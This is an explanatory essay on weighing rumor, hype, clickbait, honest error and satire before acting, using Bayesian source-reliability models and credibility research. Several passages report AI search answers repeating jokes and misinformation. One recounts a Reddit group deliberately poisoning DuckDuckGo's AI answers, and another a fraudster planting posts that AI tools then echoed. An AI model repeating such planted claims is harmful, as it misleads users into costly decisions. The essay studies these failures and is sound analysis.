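# How agents should weigh low-quality but non-malicious sources before acting

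## What counts as a low-quality but non-malicious source

A low-quality, non-malicious source is often wrong through carelessness, haste or the pursuit of attention, but does not aim to harm or manipulate its audience. Examples include neighborhood gossip, excited press releases, misleading headlines and jokes taken at face value. An agent, meaning a person, institution or AI system that takes in information and then decides what to do, will encounter a lot of this material if it reads widely. Some of it is true and appears nowhere else, so the agent cannot discard it all. It has to decide how much a weak report should change its beliefs, and how much more it needs to know before acting on them.

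In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, short machine-written answers above its ordinary search results, to everyone in the United States. Fortune (2024) reported that one advised users to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce" to keep the cheese on a pizza. Popular Science's *Google's AI Overview tells you to eat glue. (Don't.)* traced the tip to a decade-old joke on Reddit, a discussion forum. Another answer recommended eating rocks, apparently based on an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper.

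Nobody planted the glue joke for a machine to find. The advice about eating rocks had a similar origin, according to *AI Overviews*, the blog post in which Google explained the errors. Practically no one had asked how many rocks to eat, and hardly anyone had written seriously about it, which Google calls a "data void". But a geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject on its website, and the AI Overview linked to it. Google added that many of the screenshots circulating that week were fake, including some about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. Anyone following the story therefore had to sort out which reports of bad answers were real, and Google had a stake in calling them fake.

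Results since then are mixed. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. In the same month, several models gave misinformation when Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked them about fake content and false claims then circulating online. They did so both before and after the charity had written about the claims.

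### Language models that read the web

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. It answers a question by producing a likely continuation, and on its own it can draw only on what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software first fetches documents that seem relevant to the question and gives them to the model, which composes its answer from them. A search agent is a language model that runs its own searches, reads the results, searches again if something is missing, and then answers or acts, for instance by placing an order.

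Older RAG systems typically drew on fairly small, vetted collections. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) points out that assistants on the open web lack this protection and have to filter documents of every tone, purpose and quality. AI Overviews works on the open web. Google built it on top of its web ranking and restricted it to information that top results support, so the company maintains that it generally does not "hallucinate", or make things up. Ahdritz and Kleiman call the glue and rock answers hallucinations. The disagreement is mostly about the word, since on both accounts the model drew on real pages and wrongly took them seriously.

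### Rumor, hype, clickbait, honest error and satire

A rumor is a claim that circulates before anyone has verified it. In *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues (2017) object to recent work that defines a rumor as false information. They keep the older usage, in which a rumor can turn out to be true, partly or wholly false, or never be resolved. Defining every rumor as false would decide in advance how much to believe one.

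PolitiFact traced a typical case in 2025. At the end of August, a diplomatic correspondent posted on X that President Trump had no public events all weekend and probably had not been seen that day. The post drew 33.9 million views. Another account reposted it with a joke that Trump had likely died, which drew 14.3 million views. Trump did have no public events, but he had not died. *Learning Reporting Dynamics during Breaking News for Rumour Detection in Social Media* quotes DiFonzo and Bordia's fuller definition of rumors, which says they arise in ambiguity or danger and help people make sense of things and manage risk. This case fits that definition, which does not include an intent to deceive.

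Hype is a claim stated more strongly than its evidence allows, often built on a true core. Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, cites a 2016 Washington Post headline about a stem cell experiment that had "stunned" Stanford researchers and helped a stroke patient walk. The trial had eighteen patients and could test only whether the treatment was safe. The article acknowledged this but also dwelt on neuroscientists' excitement and the implications for Alzheimer's disease, while six of the patients had suffered serious adverse effects. Intemann argues that a writer can mislead in this way without intending to and without writing anything strictly false. Intemann applies the term only to exaggerated benefits, but exaggerated dangers distort a reader's estimate just as badly, so it makes sense to count them too.

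Clickbait is a headline or post written to win clicks by withholding or exaggerating what the content says. *Te Ahorré Un Click* (2025) defines it more narrowly as deliberately leaving out part of the information to make readers curious. *Tabloids in the Era of Social Media* (2017) gives the example "This Twitter User Says She Was Suspended After Criticising Taylor Swift", where only the article reveals who "this" is. The article itself may be accurate. Clickbait does the most damage to agents that read only headlines and search snippets, because the missing information may determine whether the claim is of any use.

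Honest error needs less explanation. Someone on a travel forum gives last year's bus timetable, believing it still holds.

Satire read literally, as in the rocks example, differs from the other sources in this group because the satirist never asserted the claim. The reader made the mistake by failing to exercise what Padilla Cruz (2016) calls "hermeneutical vigilance", which means checking whether one has understood what the speaker meant, as distinct from checking whether the speaker is right.

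### Epistemic vigilance

The idea of a low-quality but non-malicious source extends the work of Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), who argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others, whether accidental or intentional. Epistemic vigilance is the capacity to judge communicated information by its source and its content. It is the opposite of blind trust, but it is compatible with trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because everyone casually watches where others are going and pays closer attention when somebody starts to weave.

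On a rival view, people believe what they hear by default and examine it only afterwards. The best-known support comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, whose participants read statements about the meaning of Hopi words ("A Monishna is a star"), each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. When something distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that these statements didn't matter to the participants, who therefore had no reason to make the effort to doubt them. Later experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements that would be informative if false, and the automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues' explanation seems a fair reading of this evidence, which also suggests that how carefully people read trivia is a poor guide to how carefully they read what matters to them.

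Vigilance toward the source involves judging whether an informant is competent (she has genuine information) and benevolent (she intends to share it). Both vary with topic, audience and circumstances. The forum user with the old timetable means well but lacks the facts. A clickbait writer may have the facts but not care much whether the reader gets them. Sperber and colleagues count indifference, as well as malevolence, as a failure of benevolence.

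Vigilance toward the content means checking whether a claim fits what the listener already believes. Checking it against every belief would take too long, so on this account people use only the few background beliefs they already needed to understand the sentence. When a claim conflicts with those beliefs, the listener has to doubt the claim or revise a belief. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner, the listener rejects the report. But someone who guesses that a man is about twenty-two will drop that guess if the man says he is twenty-nine. The choice is harder when a trusted source contradicts a firm belief, because it is not obvious which one the listener should trust less. The advice to put glue in pizza sauce should have been an easy case, since almost everyone knows enough about glue to reject it whoever gives it.

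A news feed shows a selection of what people say, and claims that attract attention are more likely to be included. The claims a reader sees there could therefore be wrong far more often than the people who make them usually are, even if nobody is lying. Sperber and colleagues hold that other people are generally mistaken no more often than we are, so the main reason for vigilance is the risk of deception. That is plausible for conversation, but their account needs adjusting for the web.

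### Careless sources and adversaries

Indifferent and malevolent sources both make false statements, but they call for different defenses. If 30 of the last 100 checkable claims on a gossip site proved false, and its writers go on working as before, about 30 of the next 100 will be false as well. The writers do not know how any particular reader decides what to believe, and they would make the same mistakes whatever the reader's rule was. The site's track record, meaning the share of its past checkable claims that proved true, is therefore informative, because nobody is managing it with this reader in mind. If the site turns out to be bad on illnesses and good on film casting, the reader can use that too.

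An adversary chooses its messages to get past the reader's rule for deciding what to trust. If the reader trusts any source with a 95% accuracy record, the adversary publishes true, harmless items until it has that record, then lies when it would benefit. It sets up several sites to deceive a reader who wants to see a claim in more than one place.

In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo displayed an AI-generated answer saying that Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President JD Vance. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) attributes the error partly to bad aggregation and partly to a coordinated campaign on r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members write misinformation for AI models to absorb. The company said that someone had "deliberately tricked" its tool (AI Incident Database, 2026). Ordinary death rumors, like the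 one about Trump the previous August, tend to grow out of some real absence or illness, so experience with them would have been little help against a story invented to mislead AI models. DuckDuckGo fixed the result, but the group's members can study the fix and write around it, whereas the person who wrote the pizza joke was never going to respond to anything Google did.

The boundary is less clear for a large platform than for a single reader, because people who write for clicks adapt to whatever a major search engine rewards but not to one person's habits. A filter that works well for one agent may become less useful once millions of copies of that agent use it, even if nobody means the reader any harm.

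Sellers and publicists fall in between. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom one can generally trust on Japanese prints, "but less so when she is selling one herself". She is as competent as before, but her interest biases what she says in a predictable direction. A buyer who knows of that interest can discount her praise and take any flaw she admits very seriously. Intemann lists companies, universities, funding agencies, scientists and journalists among those who may hype research. Some writers also treat as hype Theranos's promise of many diagnostic tests from one drop of blood, but Intemann considers it a rather clear case of fraud because the company had fabricated what its technology could do. An interested source therefore counts as non-malicious if it oversells something real, but not if it makes up what it is selling.

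### Consequential actions and the two ways to go wrong

How much a source's low quality matters depends on what the agent does next. An action is consequential if a mistake would do serious damage, if the action is hard to reverse, or if the harm would fall on other people. Zubiaga and colleagues recount a rumor from the 2011 earthquake in Japan that the rain might contain harmful chemicals, with a warning to carry an umbrella. The rumor was false, but it was reasonable to act on the warning before anyone had confirmed it, because carrying an umbrella for a day takes almost no effort.

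The higher the stakes, as when sending money, the more probable a claim should be before an agent acts on it. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports FBI allegations that an Oregon man posed as a professional football player and, with an accomplice, took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women through fake investments. Some of the women took out loans to invest. Some became suspicious and looked him up, and search engines and AI tools occasionally confirmed his story because they had picked up his own false posts. He planted those lies deliberately, but the loans would have been just as hard to undo if the confirmation had come from a careless fan page.

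An agent can fail by believing too much, as AI Overviews did with the glue, or by dismissing too much. Social media sometimes outpace professional newsrooms, as Zubiaga and colleagues note, and in emergencies they carry eyewitness reports that rescuers can use. An agent that ignored every unverified post would avoid repeating hoaxes but would also miss people asking for help. A good reader has discrimination, the ability to separate true claims from false ones and sound evidence from unsound. Blanket suspicion is much easier to produce, but it is no substitute because it lowers trust in true and false claims alike. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) apply Sperber's distinction between source and content to language models. They found that where their warnings made models trust impossible statistics less, the models generally trusted valid ones less too.

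Google had to choose between these errors in 2024. In its post, Google described forums as often a great source of authentic, first-hand information, but announced limits on satire and on user-written content that could yield misleading advice. It also switched AI Overviews off for the notorious queries. According to Ahdritz and Kleiman, they were still off for those queries in July 2025, more than a year later. This prevented another answer about glue, but also a correct answer about how to keep cheese on a pizza.

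## How much one report should change a belief

Suppose a gossip site reports that a city's mayor has resigned. Before reading the story, a reader who had seen no other coverage but knew how often such claims are true would have given this one a 5% chance. The story should raise that estimate by an amount that depends on how likely the site would be to publish the claim if it were true, compared with if it were false.

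### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) explains this with a pregnancy test. The maker tries the test on many women and records how often it comes out positive for those who prove to be pregnant and for those who do not. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the rate among pregnant women divided by the rate among the others.

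Now suppose that the city has a careful newspaper. The probability that it would have reported the mayor's resignation by now is 0.6 if she has resigned and 0.01 if she hasn't, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 60. That raises odds of 1 to 19 (5%) to 60 to 19, or about 76%. The gossip site would also have run the story with probability 0.6 if it were true, but with probability 0.2 if it were false. Its report has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the same starting odds only to 3 to 19, or about 14%.

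Out of 1,000 stories like this one, 50 are true. The newspaper prints 30 of the true ones and about 10 of the false ones, so about 76% of the stories it prints are true. The gossip site also prints 30 true stories, but it prints 190 false ones, so only about 14% of its stories are true. Since both print the same number of true stories, the difference comes entirely from how many false ones they print.

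| Source | Reports it if true | Reports it if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a report | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful newspaper | 0.6 | 0.01 | 60 | 76% | 2.1% |
| Gossip site | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 14% | 2.6% |
| Site that prints almost any exciting claim | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| The city's own website | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | 98% | 0.3% |

When a site prints almost any exciting claim, a reader learns almost nothing about whether a story is true from finding it there, because the site would probably have printed it even if it were false. This holds even though the site will have carried most of the true stories and its owners can claim to have had them first.

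The probability of reporting a false claim is the most important number, but it is hard to know. If the newspaper prints a tenth of the false stories rather than a hundredth, its ratio drops from 60 to 6 and the reader's belief should rise only to 24%. Hahn and colleagues point out that such misjudgments may do little harm in the long run, because many independent reports will still bring the reader to the truth as long as she is right that a report counts for a claim rather than against it. This doesn't help a reader who has only one report, or ten copies of the same one.

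How a story reaches the reader also affects how much it should change her belief, even when the source stays the same. Suppose she sees the gossip site only through a social media feed, which shows her half of the site's true stories and 90% of its false ones because the false ones are more entertaining. Her chance of seeing the story is then 0.3 if it is true and 0.18 if it is false. The ratio falls to about 1.7, so her belief should rise only to 8%.

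The same rule applies to a source's silence. The newspaper stays silent with probability 0.4 if there was a resignation and 0.99 if there wasn't, so its silence has a ratio of about 0.4 and lowers the reader's belief from 5% to 2.1%. Silence on the city's own website, which would almost certainly have announced the news, lowers it to 0.3%. A reader could have reasoned this way in August 2025, when posts spread suggesting that President Trump had died. Large newsrooms would have reported a president's death very soon after learning of it, so the rumor became steadily less credible as the weekend went on without such a report. Silence is much weaker evidence in the first few minutes, or from a source that does not cover the subject.

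### When the reader does not know whether the source is reliable

Few readers know how often a site prints false stories. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, offer a model for someone who does not even know whether the source is reliable. They wrote about scientific instruments, and their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology* applies the same model to witnesses.

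The source is reliable with probability r. A reliable source says yes if the claim is true and no if it is false. Otherwise the source is a randomizer, which says yes with probability a whether or not the claim is true. The reader's prior belief in the claim is h. In this model, the source's reliability is independent of whether the claim is true.

A yes can come about in two ways. Either the source is reliable and the claim is true, which has probability hr, or the source is a randomizer and happens to say yes, which has probability (1 − r)a. The total probability of a yes is hr + (1 − r)a. If the claim is true, the probability of a yes is r + (1 − r)a. Multiplying this by h and dividing by the total gives

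belief after a yes = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

The same total shows what the reader should now think of the source. Only the part hr comes from a reliable source, so

trust after a yes = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

Trust falls when this is less than r. Dividing both sides by r and rearranging gives h(1 − r) < (1 − r)a, so trust falls exactly when h is below a. The reader thinks the claim is true with probability h, so she expects a reliable source to say yes with that probability, while a randomizer would say yes with probability a. If a is larger, a randomizer is more likely than a reliable source to say yes, so a yes lowers her trust.

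The gossip site's behavior fits this model with r = 0.4 and a = 1/3. Its chance of running a false story is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, and its chance of running a true one is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, as before. When it reports the mayor's resignation, the reader's belief rises from 5% to 14%, and her trust in the site falls from 40% to 9%. The newspaper fits the model with r = 0.59 and a of about 0.024. The same unlikely story *raises* her trust in the newspaper from 59% to 75%, because a newspaper that did not know the truth would almost never print such a story. An implausible claim therefore counts against a source only if that source readily makes such claims.

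Sperber and colleagues' listener had to doubt either a surprising claim or her own beliefs. On this model she does some of both, and how much of each depends on the numbers. People seem to do something similar. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) told participants that Michael, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, had recommended either plenty of fluids or valium for a severe cough. Participants gave more weight to claims from the more reliable sources, and they also thought less of a source that said something unexpected. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch likewise found experimental support for Bovens and Hartmann's account of how trust changes.

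The loss of trust carries over to the site's next story. Suppose the gossip site now reports that a local football club is about to be sold, a claim unrelated to the mayor that the reader also thought 5% likely. Since her trust in the site is now 9%, she should raise her belief in the sale only to 6.4%. She should then lower her trust in the site to 1.5% and her belief in the story about the mayor to 6.4%, because she has more reason to think that the site prints whatever it hears. Bovens and Hartmann found a related effect in testing a scientific hypothesis. If an instrument is probably unreliable and tends to give positive results, a second positive result, on a different prediction of the hypothesis, can leave a scientist less confident in the hypothesis than she was after the first.

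The parameter a is also useful for sources with a stake in what they report, such as Joan, the expert with a Japanese print to sell. Suppose a buyer thinks the print is equally likely to be sound or damaged, and gives Joan a 40% chance of being fully candid. If she is not candid, she calls the print sound 95% of the time, regardless of its condition. Her praise then raises the buyer's belief that it is sound from 50% to only 63%, while an admission of damage lowers it to 7%. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* separately represents the direction of a source's bias, the strength of that bias and the source's expertise. That seems worthwhile when a reader knows something about all three, but she would need more evidence to set the extra numbers.

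Sources often report only a sign that a claim is true, rather than the claim itself. For example, a press release says that a drug shrank tumors in mice, but the reader wants to know whether it will help patients. Bovens and Hartmann add two probabilities for this: p that the sign appears if the claim is true, and q that it appears if the claim is false. In their example, p is 3/4, q is 1/4, and h, r and a are all 1/2. A positive report then raises belief in the claim from 50% to 62.5%, compared with 75% if the source had reported on the claim directly. Even if the reader knew the press office was perfectly accurate about the mice, its report could not raise her belief above 75% in this example. Checking that a hyped article has its facts right may therefore add little support for the headline, because accurate facts can still be weak evidence for it.

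Under a strict reading of the model, a source that says yes on Monday and no on Tuesday about the same unchanged fact cannot be fully reliable, so trust in it falls to zero and the reader returns to her prior belief. A newspaper that corrects an error would therefore be trusted less than one that repeats it. In *Formal models of source reliability*, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) reasonably defend the model as a minimal picture of a source the reader knows almost nothing about. They compare it with a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson. In Olsson's model, reliability is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the probability that the source says yes if the claim is true, and also that it says no if the claim is false. A source with a reliability of one half is guessing. Below one half, it is wrong more often than right, and a reader who knew this would believe the opposite of what it said.

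### Judging sources by whether they agree with you

In both models, the reader should revise her trust in a source by comparing what it says with what she already believes. This can quickly go wrong if her beliefs are mistaken. If a second reader is 95% sure that the mayor has resigned, the gossip site's report of the resignation raises his trust in it from 40% to 66%, while the first reader's trust falls to 9%. If the site then reports something unrelated that both thought 20% likely, he should raise his belief in that claim to 63% and she should raise hers to 25%. They have read the same two stories, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake. *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* (Henderson and Gebharter, 2021) shows more generally that different initial views of a source's reliability can be enough to make Bayesian reasoners' beliefs diverge.

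In Olsson's model, evidence for a claim can even lower a reader's belief in it. Suppose she starts at 5% and expects the source to be right two times in three, but is unsure of that estimate. The source gives her three separate pieces of evidence for the claim. After the first, her belief rises to 9.5% and her estimate of the source's reliability falls to 0.52. After the second, her belief reaches 10.4%, but the estimate falls to 0.43. Because that is below one half, she treats the third piece as evidence against the claim, and her belief drops to 8.1%. If the claim is true and the source is good, her mistaken distrust keeps her from learning the truth.

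Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) used simulations in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* to measure how much this matters. An artificial agent received ten reports from one source about one claim. It started with 50% belief in the claim and an average trust in the source of two thirds, and revised both after each report using Olsson's formulas. A second agent kept its trust fixed at 0.66. A third knew the source's true accuracy, which gave an upper limit on performance. The simulations covered every accuracy from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with 1,000 runs at each setting. Each agent's score was the squared difference between its final belief and the truth.

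The agent that adjusted its trust in its source was about as accurate as the agent that never tried to judge its source, and slightly less accurate when the source was good. If the source was usually wrong, both agents ended up believing falsehoods, even though Olsson's model allows for such a source. The agent that adjusted its trust began with mild trust, so it took consistent false reports as a sign that the source was right. Merdes and colleagues later added an agent that used Bovens and Hartmann's formulas one report at a time, and its results were almost identical. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, call the earlier findings "disastrous".

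When the agents knew how often claims of this kind were true, the one using Olsson's model estimated its source's reliability better and made smaller errors with bad sources. But when nearly all such claims were true, or nearly all were false, it relied on that knowledge so heavily that it almost ignored the reports, and with a good source it did worse than the agent with fixed trust.

The damage grows when agents talk to each other. In their 2024 paper, Hahn and colleagues simulated groups of 30, 60 and 90 agents and called a group polarized if at least one member was above 99.9% on a claim and another was below 0.1%. Among isolated agents, polarization sometimes occurred when they adjusted their trust in sources based on agreement, but never when their trust was fixed. Communication made it more common in both cases. Polarization was worst when agents both communicated and adjusted their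 trust, and it increased with group size. The agents had no loyalties or feelings, and their only goal was accuracy. von Sydow and colleagues followed similar groups over time. Agents that adjusted their trust learned faster at first, but when sources were 66% accurate, agents with fixed trust later overtook them. By then, some groups had split into camps that each treated the other's reports as evidence for its own side.

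One defense of Bayes' rule is that these agents misapply it. After each report, they treat their revised belief and revised trust as unrelated, although the report has linked them. As a result, the order of the reports affects their conclusions. A correct calculation would weigh all the reports together. Merdes and colleagues accept this, but object that in such a calculation only the initial trust affects the final belief, so it is not a way of learning whom to trust. Their objection has some force when all the reports concern a single claim, but much less when the source moves on to unrelated claims. For example, the reader's lower trust in the gossip site after the story about the mayor was the right starting point for judging the story about the football club.

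Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, give a more encouraging answer, with a serious condition attached. Their reader meets a long series of different questions. On each she forms her own view, independently of the source, and then sees how well the source's reports match it. They measure accuracy as a correlation with the truth, and bias as a correlation with one political side's position where that position is unrelated to the truth. In the long run her trust settles at

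trust = source's accuracy + (reader's bias × source's bias) / reader's accuracy

If the reader has no bias, the second term vanishes and she learns the true accuracy of every source, however poor her own judgment is. If she has a small bias that she does not know about, dividing by her own low accuracy magnifies it. Suppose her accuracy is 0.2 and her bias is 0.1. She gives a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.5 a trust of 0.5, but she gives a source with an accuracy of 0.3 and a bias of 0.6 in her direction a trust of 0.6. She therefore prefers the less accurate source, while a reader with the opposite bias gives it no trust. Reading more widely may not fix this, because in the model exposure to many sources sometimes reduces the disagreement and sometimes makes it worse.

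These results conflict less than they seem to. In the simulations, the agent judges a source using a belief that the source helped to form. Gentzkow and colleagues' reader uses a view that the source has not influenced, and she averages over many questions. Agreement with the reader is therefore some guide to a source's accuracy when her opinion rests on separate and reasonably unbiased knowledge, as almost anyone's opinion about eating glue does. It is a poor guide on a contested political question, where she may have a slant she cannot see. But Gentzkow and colleagues also show that a reader needs something she trusts to be unbiased, or she would never find out which sources are accurate.

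### Scoring a source on settled claims

It is safer to judge a site's track record by what actually happened. The maker of the pregnancy test checks its results against who turns out to be pregnant, not against what seemed plausible. A reader can likewise add a claim to the site's record only when something other than the site and her own opinion has settled it, such as a court ruling or the mayor appearing at work. Until then, she can let her doubts lower her belief in the story without recording it as an error by the site. She will be slower to drop a bad source, but she will not mark down a good one for telling her something true that she did not expect.

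von Sydow and colleagues raise a philosophical difficulty. Scoring by outcomes assumes that the outcomes are certain, and people learn of outcomes through observations and reports that could themselves be wrong. They accept that the method makes sense in practice, since there is an obvious difference between a test of unknown quality and the later birth of a baby. A more practical limitation is that many claims never get settled, and a witness in a trial may be someone the court will hear only once. Hahn and colleagues suggest falling back on features that have gone with accuracy in other people's past reports, or else simply assuming that an unknown source is moderately reliable. In view of the simulations, that last suggestion is better than it sounds.

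Even where claims do get settled, a reader may have only a handful of them. If a new site has been right three times out of three, its track record is 100%, but nobody should conclude that it is infallible. The usual remedy is a beta prior, which amounts to starting the count with some imaginary cases. With a prior of beta(A, B), the reader acts as though she had already seen A correct claims and B wrong ones. After s more correct claims and f more wrong ones, her estimate is

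(A + s) / (A + B + s + f)

The agents in the simulations started from a beta(2, 1) prior, which puts a site's estimated accuracy at 2/3 before any evidence. Three correct claims raise the estimate to 5/6, or 83%, whereas a single wrong claim at the start would have lowered it to 50%. The estimate is still uncertain after three correct claims, with a 95% probability that the site's long-run accuracy lies between about 48% and 99%. After 70 correct claims in 100, the prior has little effect, the estimate is 70%, and the range has narrowed to roughly 61% to 78%.

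When a reader has checked only a few of a source's claims, the prior strongly affects her estimate of its reliability, so she should base the prior on what she knows of similar sources. If gossip sites in general are right about 30% of the time, she might start a new one at beta(3, 7). Three correct claims out of three would then raise her estimate only to 46%.

A 70% track record means the site's next story has a 70% chance of being true only if that story is like the earlier ones. To find the likelihood ratio, the reader has to divide the odds given by the track record by the odds that such claims were true before the site picked them. If 44% of the rumors that reach the site are true and 70% of those it prints are true, the ratio is about 3, the same as for the gossip site at the start. If she thought a story was 5% likely, she should then raise that to 14%, well short of 70%. A report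 from a site with a 90% record should not change her belief if 90% of the claims the site chose from were true anyway.

Even 14% may be too high if the site is less careful with sensational stories than with dull ones, so it is worth keeping a separate record for each kind if there are enough settled cases.

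## Judging the source: what people rely on and what predicts accuracy

Few readers track how often a site's claims prove correct, and nobody has such a record for a site they have just found. Instead, they rely on visible cues, such as a familiar name or a large number of likes. Psychologists have measured how much such cues change people's beliefs since the 1950s, but some cues that people readily follow are poor guides to whether a source is accurate.

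### How a name changes what readers believe

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles on disputed questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Each article ended with the name of its supposed source. Some students read the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy, while others read it attributed to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% considered trustworthy. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately after reading and four weeks later, and 61 of them attended all three sessions.

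Hovland and Weiss counted how often an article moved a student toward its conclusion and subtracted how often it moved one away. The net figure was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. But students learned the facts about equally well from both, answering 84% and 81.5% of the quiz questions correctly. Giving the trusted sources' conclusions more weight seems sensible, because the articles for and against each conclusion used nearly the same facts and differed mainly in emphasis. A reader who can't check whether the emphasis is fair should consider who chose it.

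The size of the gap depended on the subject. Oppenheimer was far more persuasive than Pravda about submarines, but on the future of movie theaters a movie-gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than Fortune magazine, by 16.7% to 12.9%. With about thirty readings on each side, that difference could easily be chance. It could also mean that students who thought little of the columnist in general still expected her to know something about movies.

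Four weeks later the trusted sources had lost their advantage. Agreement with them had fallen by 10.7 points to about 12%, while agreement with the distrusted sources had risen by 7.4 points to about 14%, although sources such as Pravda on submarines had become no more reliable. Most students could still name the source when asked, so forgetting it does not fully explain the change. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students no longer thought of the source when they thought about the topic.

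Psychologists call a delayed rise in agreement with a distrusted source the sleeper effect. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 sets of data on it and measured change in standard deviations, a unit in which 0.2 conventionally counts as small and 0.8 as large. People who had reason to distrust a message moved toward it over time by 0.08, but so did people who had read no message. The change was clearer among people who had read a message from a credible source, whose agreement fell by 0.21. On average, then, credible sources lost their advantage mainly because people came to agree with them less.

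A real rise did appear under narrower conditions, when people cared about the subject or knew a lot about it and learned that the source was doubtful only after reading the message. They had probably thought the arguments through by then and kept their conclusions after the warning faded. A reader can easily guard against this by checking the source before reading and writing it down beside the claim.

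Kumkale and Albarracín also found that messages from credible sources were no more persuasive than messages with no source. They presume that people took the unsigned messages to be credible. Readers can reasonably assume this about a text that a university researcher hands them, but it is risky to assume it about an unsigned post in a news feed.

Cao, Hashim and Abdul Rahman (2026), in *How Heuristic Credibility Cues Shape Perceived Credibility on Social Media*, combined 18 more recent studies with 14,188 participants. Cues about the source, such as an expert or official name, raised a post's perceived credibility by 0.41 standard deviations. Social cues, such as likes and other signs of popularity, raised it by 0.19. Students responded about twice as strongly as other participants, which is a concern because the field has relied heavily on students. Newer studies also found smaller effects.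 Eighteen studies are not many for comparisons like these. The results also don't show whether readers should follow the cues, because the researchers added the cues to the posts and measured whether participants believed the posts, not whether the posts were true.

### What preschoolers do with a track record

Children as young as four can use a better cue, which is how accurate each informant has been. Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, showed three- and four-year-olds films of two women naming familiar objects. In one film, one woman named all four objects correctly, while the other called a brush a plate and a doll a cup. The women then gave competing made-up names, such as "toma" and "gobi", to unfamiliar objects, and the experimenter asked the children which name was right.

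Three-year-olds chose the name the accurate woman gave 67% of the time, and four-year-olds did so 88% of the time. In another film, one woman was wrong one time in four and the other was always wrong. The three-year-olds chose between them at random, while the four-year-olds still preferred the more accurate woman 80% of the time. In a second experiment, one woman was right three times in four and the other one time in four. The four-year-olds then preferred the more accurate woman only 62% of the time, which was still better than guessing.

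The younger children apparently stopped trusting anyone who had made a mistake. Their rule resembles the strict version of Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which a source that contradicts itself loses all trust, and it has the same drawback. Almost every source on the web has made a mistake, so a reader cannot use the rule to choose among them.

Pasquini and colleagues could not tell whether the four-year-olds tracked the number of errors or the proportion. The difference matters to an adult choosing what to read. A newspaper with 50 errors in 5,000 stories has made more mistakes than a blog with 10 errors in 20, but it is a much better source. The researchers proposed a test using three informants, who would be right four times out of four, four out of eight, and none out of four. A child who counted only errors would trust the last two equally, because each would be wrong four times.

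These children judged the women on claims they could check, since they already knew what a brush was. In later work in *Psychological Science*, Corriveau and colleagues report that evidence of accuracy can overturn preschoolers' preference for familiar people over strangers, and for adults over other children. But they also point out that informants make many claims nobody can check, including predictions.

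Adults, too, may lose trust in someone over an error without knowing its cause. Pasquini and colleagues give the example of Tony Blair, whose reputation for trustworthiness suffered badly when no weapons of mass destruction turned up in Iraq, although it remained unclear whether he had misled the public or had himself been misled by faulty intelligence. Lowering trust makes sense in either case, but the cause affects what to expect next. Someone who relied on bad intelligence may be reliable on other subjects, while someone who lied may lie again whenever it is useful.

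### Are people gullible?

The view behind Gilbert's Hopi experiments is that people believe a statement first and doubt it later. Philosophers call this view "Spinozan". On the rival "Cartesian" view, a person can take in a statement without yet believing or rejecting it. *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* defends the Spinozan view, partly on the ground that distracted people use what they have just read as a premise in further reasoning. If the Spinozan view is right, a tired reader scrolling through a feed will pick up false beliefs for lack of energy to reject them.

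Vorms and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, repeated the Hopi experiment with both plausible and implausible statements. People tended to remember false statements as true only when the statements were plausible. This is strong evidence against the idea that understanding a sentence always means accepting it, but it is consistent with the weaker idea that distracted people accept plausible falsehoods.

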